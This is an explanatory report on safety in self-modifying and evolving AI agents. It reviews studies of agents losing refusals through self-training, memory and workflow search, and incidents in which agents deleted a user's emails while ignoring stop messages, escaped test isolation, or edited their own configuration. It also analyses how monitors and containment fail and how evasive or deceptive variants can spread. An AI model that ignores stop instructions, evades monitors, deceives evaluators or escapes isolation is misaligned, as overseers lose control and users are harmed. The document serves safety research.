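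Alternatively, a model could screen every change, and people would read only those it flags. The last row below uses invented rates, assuming that the model flags 80% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones, and that its misses are independent.

| Method, for a million changes | Hours of human reading | Chance of catching the only harmful change | Chance of catching at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
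| Random 1% sample | 5,000 | 1% | 63% |
| Random 3% sample | 15,000 | 3% | 95% |
| Model screens all; people read what it flags | About 5,000 | 80% | Over 99% |

Having an accurate model screen changes first uses auditors' time far better, but the model may consistently miss the same kind of harm. If its verdicts also decide which variants the search copies, selection will favour whatever the model misses. Auditors should therefore also review a random sample of the changes it passed.

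Human readers miss harmful changes too, as the tidy-looking change in agent 114 suggests. If they recognise only half the harmful changes they read, their chance of catching at least one of a hundred by reading a 1% sample falls from 63% to 39%.

Lineage records help auditors choose which changes to read, rather than sampling at random. If the variant that developers want to release has 40 changes in its lineage, reading them all takes 20 hours, at half an hour each. That review covers every change the variant inherited within the search, but not faults in components from outside. Harmful changes in other lineages still matter if those variants could act on the outside world during the run, or if someone might release them later.

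Auditors can also sample whole variants instead of individual changes. If a harmful change has spread to 5% of a population, a random sample of 100 variants has a 99.4% chance of including at least one that carries it. Examining a whole variant takes longer than reading one change, but the further a harmful change has spread, the more likely this method is to find it.

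## Checking whether safeguards survive self-modification

Lineage records show what changed in an agent, but developers also need to know whether the changed agent still refuses harmful requests and asks before deleting files. An agent can lose these habits while learning something harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this kind of loss misevolution and reports the first systematic experiments on it.

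### Four ways to lose a safeguard

Shao and colleagues tested agents that retrain their own models, add to their memories, make or download tools, or rearrange their workflows (the order of steps and model calls in a task). Where possible, they gave an agent the same safety test before and after it changed, then tried a simple fix.

| What changed | Agent and measure | Before | After | With the fix |
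|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Absolute Zero, smaller base model: safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Model weights | SEAgent: unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Memory | SE-Agent: refusals of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | AFlow: refusals of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. All four Absolute Zero models in the study became less safe on every set of harmful requests tested. The largest drop was on malware requests, where one model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.

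SEAgent operates a computer and trains on tasks of increasing difficulty. After training, it completed 71.4% of unsafe tasks involving phishing websites, up from 18.2%. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because its success on word-processing tasks also rose, from 4.4% to 31.8%. But its score on a separate measure of unsafe intentions also got worse, and it carried out harmful instructions that it had earlier refused.

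SE-Agent, a different system despite its similar name, writes down lessons from past coding attempts. After three rounds of this on 50 ordinary software problems, its refusal rate for malware requests fell by nearly half, although its weights never changed. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that succeed) rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other quarter of its answers neither refused nor carried out the request.

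In a second memory experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models hand-written records in which a bad action had earned high ratings. The records for a medical assistant favoured reassurance over sending people to hospital. When a user reported a gunshot wound, the assistant, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggested deep breathing. On average, the models chose an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them. The researchers designed the records to mislead, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary use would create such bad precedents. However, a simulated customer-service agent did acquire a bad precedent on its own. It behaved safely for 50 rounds, then received a high rating for an unjustified refund, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

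In one experiment on tools, agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, 56% to 76% of the second tasks went wrong. In another, agents had to turn popular software projects into tools, without being warned that the projects contained hidden malicious code. The most careful of six models refused 7.3% of the projects. These agents were careless with tools, but the experiments don't show that self-modification made them more careless, because there was no earlier version of the agents to compare with.

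AFlow searches for workflows that raise a coding score. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and had a model choose among them, which raised the score from 81.6% to 93.3%. On malware requests, the model sometimes selected a detailed, harmful answer over a harmless one. But most of the drop in refusals comes from making three attempts. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three refuse 4.8% of the time, which is close to the workflow's measured refusal rate of 5.6%. The search could therefore have produced a much less safe agent even if no single attempt became less safe.

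### How far the fixes helped

None of the fixes in the table restored the original level of safety. Extra safety training on 1,000 examples recovered about 70% of what the Absolute Zero model had lost, though that model had lost little. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules recovered 28% of the lost refusals, with no change in its coding score. A safety reminder in AFlow's selection step recovered 24%.

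The largest gain came from telling agents to check downloaded projects for danger. One model's refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69.0%, but it still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. For tools that agents make themselves, Shao and colleagues propose an automatic scan of each new tool and a second check whenever an agent reuses it, but they didn't test this.

People added the AFlow reminder only after finding the faulty step. A search that keeps generating new workflows will create new weak points, so this kind of repair will usually come late.

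### Why harmless learning weakens safety

Shao and colleagues offer three hypotheses about the cause. One is that safety training is shallow, so later training easily wears it away. The self-training results fit this, because the problems Absolute Zero invented contained nothing harmful. When the researchers trained one model to imitate correct solutions instead of learning from rewards, its rate of safe answers fell to 52.3%, compared with 63.5% under the original method and 70.5% before training. They infer that optimisation pressure may be the main cause, but both methods optimise something, so the comparison shows only that the choice of method matters. Shallow safety training can't be the whole explanation either, because two of the four models were base models, which normally come without safety training, and SE-Agent's weights didn't change.

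Another suggested cause is that agents trust unchecked information too much, including their own memories. This explanation has the best support in the study, because telling agents to be more sceptical made them safer. Some of those instructions also mentioned safety directly, so reduced trust may not explain all of the improvement.

The last suggestion is that repeated feedback strengthens an agent's tendency to finish the task and please the user, at the expense of safety. Shao and colleagues didn't test this separately, but a later experiment comes close to doing so. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories of harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. The attack success rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, it rose from 17% to 23%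 on one web benchmark.

They also checked whether longer prompts caused the increase. When the same model collected memories as it worked, attack success on that benchmark rose to 22%, but an equally long prompt without memories left it at 17%. The increase therefore came from the content of the memories, which described how to complete tasks and gave no examples of refusing. This is good evidence that memories of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act, though it doesn't show that the agent's underlying preferences change.

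Some of the apparent loss of safety was a gain in ability. On the household benchmark, 18% to 39% of the changes from safe to unsafe outcomes, depending on the model, happened mainly because memories helped the agent format its commands correctly. An agent that used to fail at a harmful task and now succeeds is more dangerous, but it hasn't necessarily lost a safeguard. Testers should record refusals and successes separately.

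### Newer measurements and exceptions

One doubt about the earlier self-training results is that base models have little safety training to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) removes that doubt by testing instruction-tuned models from three families, which initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training they refused about 70% to 75%, and most of the fall came in the first 200 steps. The paper calls such losses an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two training methods, especially since the refusal rates levelled off.

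*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with agents that hadn't, with 3,435 attempts per group. The modified agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the unmodified agents had 833 (24%). Self-modification raised the failure rate, but the unmodified agents still failed three-quarters as often. The benchmark puts agents under pressure in order to expose failures, so neither rate describes ordinary use.

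Unsafe behavior learned on a harmful task can also carry over to a harmless one. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes an agent that meets a malicious task labelled "monitoring" and saves the unsafe steps as a skill. When someone later asks for ordinary monitoring, the agent retrieves the skill and does something the user never requested. Retesting the agent only on harmful requests would miss this.

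Safety doesn't always decline. SEAgent's unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving captchas and stayed at zero on social media tasks, although each category had only about 14 tasks. When Shao and colleagues had people check one run of the misleading-records experiment, GPT-5 had made no unsafe choices in the sales and finance cases. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusing harmful tasks largely prevented the rise in attack success, but also made the agents refuse too much, so they completed fewer harmless tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine also made some progress in finding agents that invent fewer tool calls, because its score rewarded fewer invented calls. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how drift can happen when the selection rule leaves out safety, and doesn't claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

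### Reports from agents in use

Sheth and colleagues cite three cases from outside the laboratory, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The best-documented case is the OpenClaw agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, after losing her instruction to ask first. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces Yue's account and describes the screenshots. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue thinks her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compression, which erased the instruction. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

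The screenshots are good evidence of what the agent did, but the explanation for it is Yue's own diagnosis. The lost instruction may explain why the deletions began, but it doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop.

The second case is the OpenClaw agent that added instructions to its configuration file, SOUL.md. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to an online report by CrewClaw, but they give no logs, no named user and no test of the agent before and after the change. Two other sources make the incident plausible but don't confirm it. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's description of the software, explains that agents can edit the text files that shape their behaviour and that SOUL.md is already in the prompt when an agent starts work. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user reports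 that OpenClaw updated its instruction files by itself.

The third case has by far the most data but is the least informative about safety. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 148,000 agents during the first month of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It measured how closely the meaning of an agent's posts and comments matched its profile. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. Posts paired with random profiles had a median similarity of 0.491, so the agents started only slightly above chance. The match also weakened after an agent's most popular post. The average fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of 9,214 agents showed a decline.

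This measure would count an agent whose profile mentions chess as drifting if it discussed cooking. It is also unclear whether popularity caused the change. More than half of all posts, and 96% of those on 9 February, were commands for trading a token, which resemble hardly any agent's profile. The platform also kept changing. Agents regularly downloaded instruction files from Moltbook, and *Form Without Function* (2026) identified six changes to these files, one of which coincided with an 88% fall in new agents' activity. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about incentives. It found that agents did not systematically adapt what they wrote to upvotes and comments, and that the changes looked much like chance.

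### Erosion without selection for harm

The laboratory experiments show that safeguards can erode even when nothing selects for harm. Absolute Zero trained on coding problems, and AFlow chose workflows by their coding scores. Because neither process took safety into account, nothing in them protected the safeguards.

These studies don't establish that evolution favours harmful agents. Harmful variants would have to leave more descendants than safe variants of equal ability, which none of the studies measured. Most followed a single agent as it changed. The customer-service agent is the closest case, because a high rating reinforced a bad habit, but nobody copied that agent or compared its descendants with a safer agent's. A direct test would put matched pairs of safe and unsafe variants into the same search and count their descendants.

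Regular tests and repairs may be enough if safety erodes only because nothing protects it. But if selection favours unsafe variants, it will tend to undo each repair, and developers will have to change what the search rewards.

### When to retest

Developers should retest an agent before deploying any change to its weights, standing instructions, tools or workflow. Shao and colleagues recommend such a check to people who deploy these agents. Memory changes too often for a full test after every entry, so developers could test after a fixed number of entries and after any unusually strong feedback. Testing every ten rounds was enough to catch the refund habit soon after it appeared.

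Moving a tool to a new kind of work should also trigger a test. In one of the experiments, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which could identify patients. Physical wear also matters for robots. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that safety checks in simulation become unreliable when the model of the robot's body is outdated.

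Some changes come from outside the agent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Agents that rely on an online model therefore need regular testing, even if their own code stays the same. At least one test should run long enough for the software to compress the conversation, to check whether the agent still obeys an instruction given at the start.

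### What to compare, and when to stop

Testers need to compare each new version with both its parent and the last version that people approved. The first comparison helps to locate a harmful change, and the second shows how much safety the lineage has lost in total. The test prompts must stay the same, because refusal rates can differ between set-ups even when the model hasn't changed. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, one unmodified model refused 36.3% of malware requests in one set-up and 46.3% in another.

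Suppose the approved version refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. The developers reject any version that refuses over 10 fewer than its parent, and they stop the run if a version refuses over 30 fewer than the approved one. Each generation then loses exactly 10:

| Generation | Refusals per 1,000 | Loss since parent | Loss since approved version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | – | – | Approved |
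| 1 | 980 | 10 | 10 | Continue |
| 2 | 970 | 10 | 20 | Continue |
| 3 | 960 | 10 | 30 | Continue |
| 4 | 950 | 10 | 40 | Stop |
| 20, if only parents count | 790 | 10 | 200 | Continue |

With only the parent rule, every generation passes, yet by generation 20 the agent fails to refuse 210 requests, up from 10. In general, if each generation may lose up to $d$ and the total limit is $D$, an agent that loses $d$ every generation reaches the limit after $D/d$ generations, which is three here.

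The parent comparison is also too noisy to detect such small losses. Two independent tests of this size can easily differ by about 11 refusals by chance, so a loss of 10 could be luck, while a loss of 40 is well outside that range. Developers can measure the noise in their own test by running it twice on the approved version. In an earlier study that *A Calibrated Instrument* cites, answers from the same version of a model differed from its earlier ones 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Because such differences partly cancel out in a total, the useful measure of noise is the change in the overall score.

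A total can also hide a serious local failure. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents' average performance could improve while a few of them got much worse. It measured ability, but the same could happen to safety, so each type of harm needs its own limit. For the most serious types, such as disabling a monitor, one confirmed failure should stop the run. The test should also include harmless tasks, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score.

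### Going back to a safer version

After a stop, developers need an earlier version to return to. Generation 3 passed, but it had used up the whole allowance, so the next small loss would stop the run again. Returning to the approved version is safer unless someone can find and repair the cause. If the developers approved generation 3 as the new standard, the search could lose another 30 refusals, and repeated approvals would let losses accumulate, which the total limit was meant to prevent. Developers should therefore keep counting losses from the original version even when they approve a new one.

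A person should make that decision. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) concludes that it is still an open question whether a self-modifying system can preserve its safety without human input.

Ren and colleagues trace the idea of undoing self-modifications to Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which reversed changes that failed to speed up long-term reward. Such an algorithm would keep an unsafe change that sped up reward, so a safety rollback needs a separate test for which changes to undo. It must also restore everything that affects behaviour. If developers restore the old weights but leave the new memories in place, the agent may still behave just as badly. No rollback can undo what an agent has done outside the system, such as sending an email or copying itself to another machine.

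## Limiting the search, its copying and its release

Restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't undo anything the later version did outside the system. An organisation therefore also needs limits that keep a search from producing, running or spreading a dangerous variant. Each limit takes time, takes money or keeps the search from reaching some good results.

### Restricting where the search can go

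Sheth and colleagues suggest that designers could keep a search close to behaviour they already know is safe. One technique comes from safe reinforcement learning. Before the search runs a new variant, a statistical model estimates how safe the variant will be and how uncertain that estimate is. The search may run variant $x$ only if

$$m(x)-\beta\,s(x)\ge h,$$

where $m(x)$ is the estimated safety, $s(x)$ is the uncertainty, $\beta$ sets how cautious the rule is and $h$ is the minimum. Suppose $\beta$ is 2, $h$ is 0.7 and two variants both have an estimated safety of 0.9. The first resembles variants that people have already tested, so its uncertainty is only 0.05. It scores 0.8 and may run. The second is unfamiliar, with an uncertainty of 0.3, so it scores 0.3 and has to wait. Each safe test reduces the uncertainty about similar variants, and the permitted region gradually grows.

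The drawback is that the search can't jump to a distant design, even a safe one. The technique also assumes that similar variants behave similarly, which is often false for code. For example, deleting one line can remove the step where an agent asks for permission. For complex domains, Sheth and colleagues suggest using language models to judge novelty and risk, but a search can select variants that exploit the models' errors.

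Designers can also set a complexity budget, which limits how much may change from one variant to the next. This keeps changes small enough for people to understand, but it rules out improvements that need several large changes at once. Like the limits on lost refusals, the budget needs to limit the cumulative change as well as the change at each step.

*Qualixar OS* (2026) describes software for coordinating AI agents. The software combines several limits of this kind, deliberately giving up unlimited improvement. It caps the reward for improvement at 0.15 per round. Its security checks run outside the self-improvement loop, and it can't change the criteria for judging its work without human approval. The loop stops for human review after five rounds or after spending three times its budget. The cap on reward is weaker than it looks, because a change that earns a small reward can still have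 large effects.

### Finding good results without producing bad ones

The limits above are only useful if a search can still find good results under them. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a "selective discovery" benchmark to measure this. The benchmark builds on an earlier system that evolved images. An image classifier scored each image for its resemblance to many kinds of object, and a MAP-Elites grid kept the best image for each kind.

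In the benchmark, the search receives a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones. The search's designers can decide which cells to favour when choosing parents. To succeed, the search must fill the wanted cells with high-scoring images without ever producing one for a forbidden cell, even if it discards it at once.

Suppose a search is meant to produce a picture of a dog but must not produce one of a wolf. Changing a promising picture of a dog could easily produce a wolf, so it might be safer to modify pictures of cats for a while. Ecoffet and colleagues think a search could use such relationships between cells to avoid forbidden results. But a search normally learns what it has made by evaluating it, which is too late if the result is forbidden, so it has to predict which changes are dangerous.

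That prediction must be very accurate. If 1% of the variants a search proposes would land in a forbidden cell, and a filter rejects 99% of these before they run, each proposal has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a failure. Over 10,000 proposals, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Reducing that to 5% would require a filter that misses only about one forbidden variant in 2,000, and a filter that strict would probably reject many good variants too.

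Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a simpler version for novelty search, in which a simulated robot must find as many new behaviors as possible without ever crashing into a wall. Both versions would show how much extra computation a search needs to reach a given level of confidence in its safety. Both are also safe to run, because a forbidden picture or a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. Ecoffet and colleagues reported no results for either.

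The benchmark specifies what the search must avoid, so it leaves out an important difficulty. In a real open-ended search, the worst product may belong to a category that nobody thought to forbid.

### Isolating the run

If designers can't rule out dangerous variants, they can at least run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what programs inside it can reach. But in 2026, isolation failed during evaluations at OpenAI and Anthropic.

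In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another despite measures to isolate them, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Cybersecurity Dive reported. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

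Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites. The company said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

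These incidents show that capable agents can get past isolation without being selected in an open-ended search. They occurred in evaluations and in Anthropic's internal use of Claude, so they aren't evidence that such selection produces agents that escape. They also suggest that organisations should check the set-up as carefully as the sandbox software. In a later review, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox tooling. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

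Stricter isolation makes an evaluation less realistic. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, so its evaluators will learn less about how Claude behaves on real websites. An open-ended search may lose even more from isolation, because the outside world can supply it with new problems.

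Isolation might also weaken safety directly. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and unchanging safety, because agents that learn only from one another inevitably lose information about the original safety constraints. This is plausible, since each generation can lose some of that information and has nowhere to recover it from. But the argument concerns agents that receive no outside feedback. A sandbox can block what agents send out and still let people send in corrections and new safety tests, so the result is a reason to keep giving agents human feedback and doesn't count against sandboxing.

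### Watching and steering the run

During the run, people can choose which variants the search copies. With a learned model of their preferences, they need to judge only some of the variants. Ecoffet and colleagues want to know which kinds of human input have the most influence. An obvious choice is to ask people about the variants on which the model is least certain. But the model may be confidently wrong about others, so people should also judge a few chosen at random.

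Sheth and colleagues point out that language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them. A search that copies whatever people approve of will favour persuasive variants as well as good ones, so people should judge variants by their test results and actions, and rely less on their descriptions of their own work.

People can't watch every action, so Sheth and colleagues recommend layers of monitoring. A cheap monitor screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable and expensive one. How much protection this gives depends on how the layers fit together. Suppose the cheap monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, the expensive monitor flags 90% and 1%, and their errors are independent:

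| Rule for stopping an action | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped, per million | Expensive checks, per million harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap monitor flags it | 95% | 20,000 | None |
| Both monitors flag it | 85.5% | 200 | 20,000 |
| Either monitor flags it | 99.5% | 29,800 | 980,000 |

Passing doubtful cases to the expensive monitor nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets through more harm than using the cheap monitor alone, because the expensive monitor sometimes clears actions that the cheap one correctly flagged. Letting either monitor stop an action is safest, but it needs almost 50 times as many checks by the expensive monitor. The rates are invented, and real monitors often share blind spots, which would make the last row worse.

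In Anthropic's current system, a classifier looks for models that try to escape a test environment or that unexpectedly have internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors read the transcripts afterwards. Ending the task at the first warning wastes some runs, which is a minor loss in an evaluation. Frequent false alarms would waste much more work in a search that runs for two weeks.

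Monitors can also become outdated as the search produces unfamiliar variants. Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that evolve alongside the search and may be open-ended themselves. *Qualixar OS* instead freezes its judges until a person approves a change, so they may miss new kinds of harm. An evolving overseer may gradually stop noticing old kinds, and someone then has to oversee it. A reasonable compromise is to update the overseer at fixed points, after people check that the new version still catches every failure the old one caught. The search would have to pause for these checks, and the collection of old failures to test would keep growing.

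### Whether safety must cost speed or novelty

These drawbacks may reflect a deeper conflict. Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between safety, speed (how quickly new products appear) and novelty (how original they are), in which "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". They call this trade-off structural, but they don't derive it from their definition of open-endedness or test it experimentally.

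As worded, the claim is too strong. Many searches waste effort recreating old designs. A search that stopped doing this would produce new variants faster and be more original without becoming less safe. The trade-off can apply only to a search that already makes the best use of its resources.

The weaker claim that nobody can maximise all three with a fixed budget is more plausible. If producing a variant takes 10 minutes and testing its safety takes 20, one computer can handle two variants an hour, compared with six if it skips the tests. Three computers would bring the rate back up to six, so the organisation can run the tests without losing speed if it spends more money.

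The conflict between safety and novelty is harder to resolve by adding computers, because they don't give people experience with an unfamiliar design, and old tests may not cover what it can do. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this tension with two imaginary societies developing the same technology. One lets scientists study and share anything, including discoveries that could lead to weapons. The other controls what they study and share, which is safer but greatly slows progress. Ecoffet and colleagues say it is unclear how to get the most benefit with the least risk. They leave open whether anyone can resolve the tension, which fits the evidence better than claiming that no search can escape it.

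The advice that Sheth and colleagues draw from the trilemma is sensible even if the trilemma is false. They want designers to state the balance they have chosen, because otherwise a project may favour speed or novelty without anyone deciding that it should. Art and games can tolerate weaker guarantees than drug discovery or medical diagnosis. Some critics say that constraints on open-ended AI will either fail or destroy its benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want broad limits on development, and that finding risks early can prevent excessive regulation later.

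### Where the OpenClaw figures come from

Sheth and colleagues give one real example of the trilemma. They report that within 60 days of launch, OpenClaw passed 300,000 users and ClawHub, its public registry of skills, grew to more than 5,400 entries, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in ClawHub.

The post cited for the last figure, Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched*, says instead that an audit in late January 2026 found the 512 vulnerabilities in the agent itself, then called Clawdbot, and classed eight of them as critical. *Second security audit (Medium article)*, a page of security notes on OpenClaw, traces the number to an automated scan named Argus and says none of the eight was exploitable as described. This page is a weak source, and its verdict needs independent checking. Still, a raw count from an automated scan is a poor measure of danger, because such scans often raise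 false alarms.

The 5,400 figure probably comes from a list that excludes much of the registry. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, describes a third-party list of "5,400+ skills filtered and categorized" from the official registry. ara.so's *awesome-openclaw-skills* describes a version of this list with over 5,200 of the registry's more than 13,729 skills. The mistake barely affects the argument, since Kaspersky estimated the whole catalogue at around 6,000 skills soon after the January audit.

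Even with the right labels, the figures wouldn't show a trade-off. The audit examined the agent's own code, so the number of skills in the registry can't explain the audit's findings. Nobody measured the novelty of the skills or compared OpenClaw with a similar product that grew more slowly.

Kaspersky's post contains better evidence that growth outpaced safety work. In less than a week, attackers published over 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub, and users downloaded them thousands of times. ClawHub had no moderation at the time. Safety work may just have started late. OpenClaw has since described automated code checks, a larger team of maintainers and controls on individual actions. This is the project's own account and doesn't measure how much safer the product became, but it is at least as consistent with a delay as with an unavoidable trade-off.

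### Controlling copying and release

After a run, the organisation has to decide which variants may leave the laboratory. Ecoffet and colleagues give biological examples that suggest caution. Breeders have successfully produced tame animals under controlled conditions, but releases into the wild have often gone badly. "Killer bees" came from an attempt to produce more honey, and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were introduced to fix.

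Müller and colleagues' original article on evolvable AI, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, proposes restricting replication, treating a model's variants as its genetic material, and changing selection so that systems that deceive people or escape control do worse than others. Each proposal intervenes in a different part of the evolutionary loop. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives more detail.

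Gating replication means that a person must approve any action by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself. Even an imperfect gate can stop a variant from spreading. Suppose each copy would make $R$ further copies, on average, before someone removes it, and the gate blocks a share $q$ of them. The number of copies shrinks over time if

$$R(1-q)<1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>1-\frac{1}{R}.$$

If each copy would make five more, the gate must block over 80% of them to keep their number from growing. At 90%, one escaped variant leads to an average of two copies in total, including itself. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for vaccination, and in both cases a new variant that can get past the barrier lowers the share blocked among all its descendants. Gating also causes delays, and people who receive hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without looking.

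Treating variants as genetic material means tracking where adapters and merged models come from and reviewing them before use, which extends lineage records beyond the laboratory. This would be a large task because adapters are easy to make and many developers share them openly. A regulator could reduce the work by limiting review to adapters for the most capable models.

Müller and colleagues propose reshaping selection through routine tests that penalize deception. An agent caught deceiving people would lose its chance to spread, even if deception made it more successful with users. But a variant that deceives people only when nobody is testing it would keep its advantage, so the tests need to change often and resemble ordinary use. Müller and colleagues also propose licensing, audits and staged releases, in which a few people use a system before everyone can.

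Rana and Singh want specific conditions for release. Besides independent logging, they list these:

| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous acquisition of cloud computing | An agent renting machines to run more copies | A person must approve extra capacity |
| No unsupervised self-deployment | A variant going into use untested | Slower updates |
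| Signed and revocable variants | Altered or withdrawn variants remaining in use | Works only on machines that check |
| Sandboxed execution | Damage to other systems | The agent can do fewer useful things |
| Shutdown tests specified in advance | Release of an agent that people can't stop | The agent may behave differently in use |

To sign a variant, the developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from its exact files. Any computer can check the signature before running the files, and if someone has changed one, the signature won't match. To revoke a variant, the developer adds it to a public list, and computers that check the list won't run it. If the signature covered an agent's memory, each edit the agent made to that memory would invalidate the signature, so developers would probably sign its weights, code and standing instructions, and control its memory separately.

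Rana and Singh require the shutdown tests to cover situations that differ from those in training. The tests should include long tasks and a full working memory, for instance, because the OpenClaw agent that ignored its user's messages to stop had behaved well on a small inbox. Rana and Singh call their conditions "explicit thresholds", but they state most of them as yes-or-no rules and don't say how many shutdown tests an agent must pass or how different the test situations must be.

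Revocation stops working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy on a machine that doesn't enforce the revocation list. Developers therefore need stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model through an online service, which they can switch off.

### Whether imperfect containment breeds evasion

All these limits face an objection from evolutionary theory. If containment catches some dangerous variants and misses others, the ones it misses leave descendants. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way, and Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to pass a test meant to remove them.

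The effect can be rapid. Take 1,000 misbehaving variants, of which ten have an inheritable trick that always gets them past the monitor. After each round, the search copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again:

| | Monitor catches 95% of the others | Monitor catches 99% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the trick at the start | 1% | 1% |
| After one round | 17% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 99% |

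The better monitor leaves about 20 survivors in the first round instead of 60, but more of them have the trick. An organisation that looked only at the falling number of detections would wrongly conclude that its variants were becoming safer.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry takes this danger seriously but argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Simon Friederich compare today's AI development to domestication, in which people can select for docility and obedience. The calculation above supports Boudry's point, because the trick spreads only if someone refills the population from the survivors. People who control copying can instead stop the run at the first detection, return to a point before the misbehaviour began and discard the whole lineage, including relatives that the monitor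 missed. This loses some good variants but stops the evasive ones from multiplying.

Müller and colleagues think even controlled breeding can go wrong, partly because of a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it. Breeding cows for more milk doesn't help them escape from the farm, but selecting AI systems for greater cognitive ability might help them escape, because the same ability could help them deceive the people selecting them. People also can't discard a lineage for misbehaviour they have never detected. This is a good argument against relying on control over copying alone, though it depends on variants having some tendency to evade control as well as the ability.

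The objection shows that removing the variants a monitor catches and carrying on with the rest is dangerous. It doesn't show that containment is useless, since without a monitor all 1,000 misbehaving variants would have survived. Using several independent monitors helps, because a trick that defeats one may fail against another. Control over copying matters more, and it is much easier to keep before release than to regain afterwards. Friederich and Boudry agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies, although they dispute how close that is.

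## Comparing lab evolution with market selection

AI systems face market selection even when nobody runs an open-ended search. Buyers keep some products and abandon others, developers build on whatever sells, and competitors imitate it. A laboratory search therefore adds to the risk only where it does something the market doesn't, or does the same thing faster. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how dangerous market selection is.

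### Competition and selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition alone could produce AI that acts against human interests. The argument rests on AI products meeting the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and selection. bturtel, in *Darwin's LLMs*, makes the same case for language models, since people have made many variants by copying and modifying base models.

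Hendrycks adds two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Suppose two companies have similar agents, and one tells its agent never to break the law while the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors will copy it. An agent that a company can't easily do without will also outlast one that is easy to switch off. As months pass without a visible mistake, companies drop their checks to save time.

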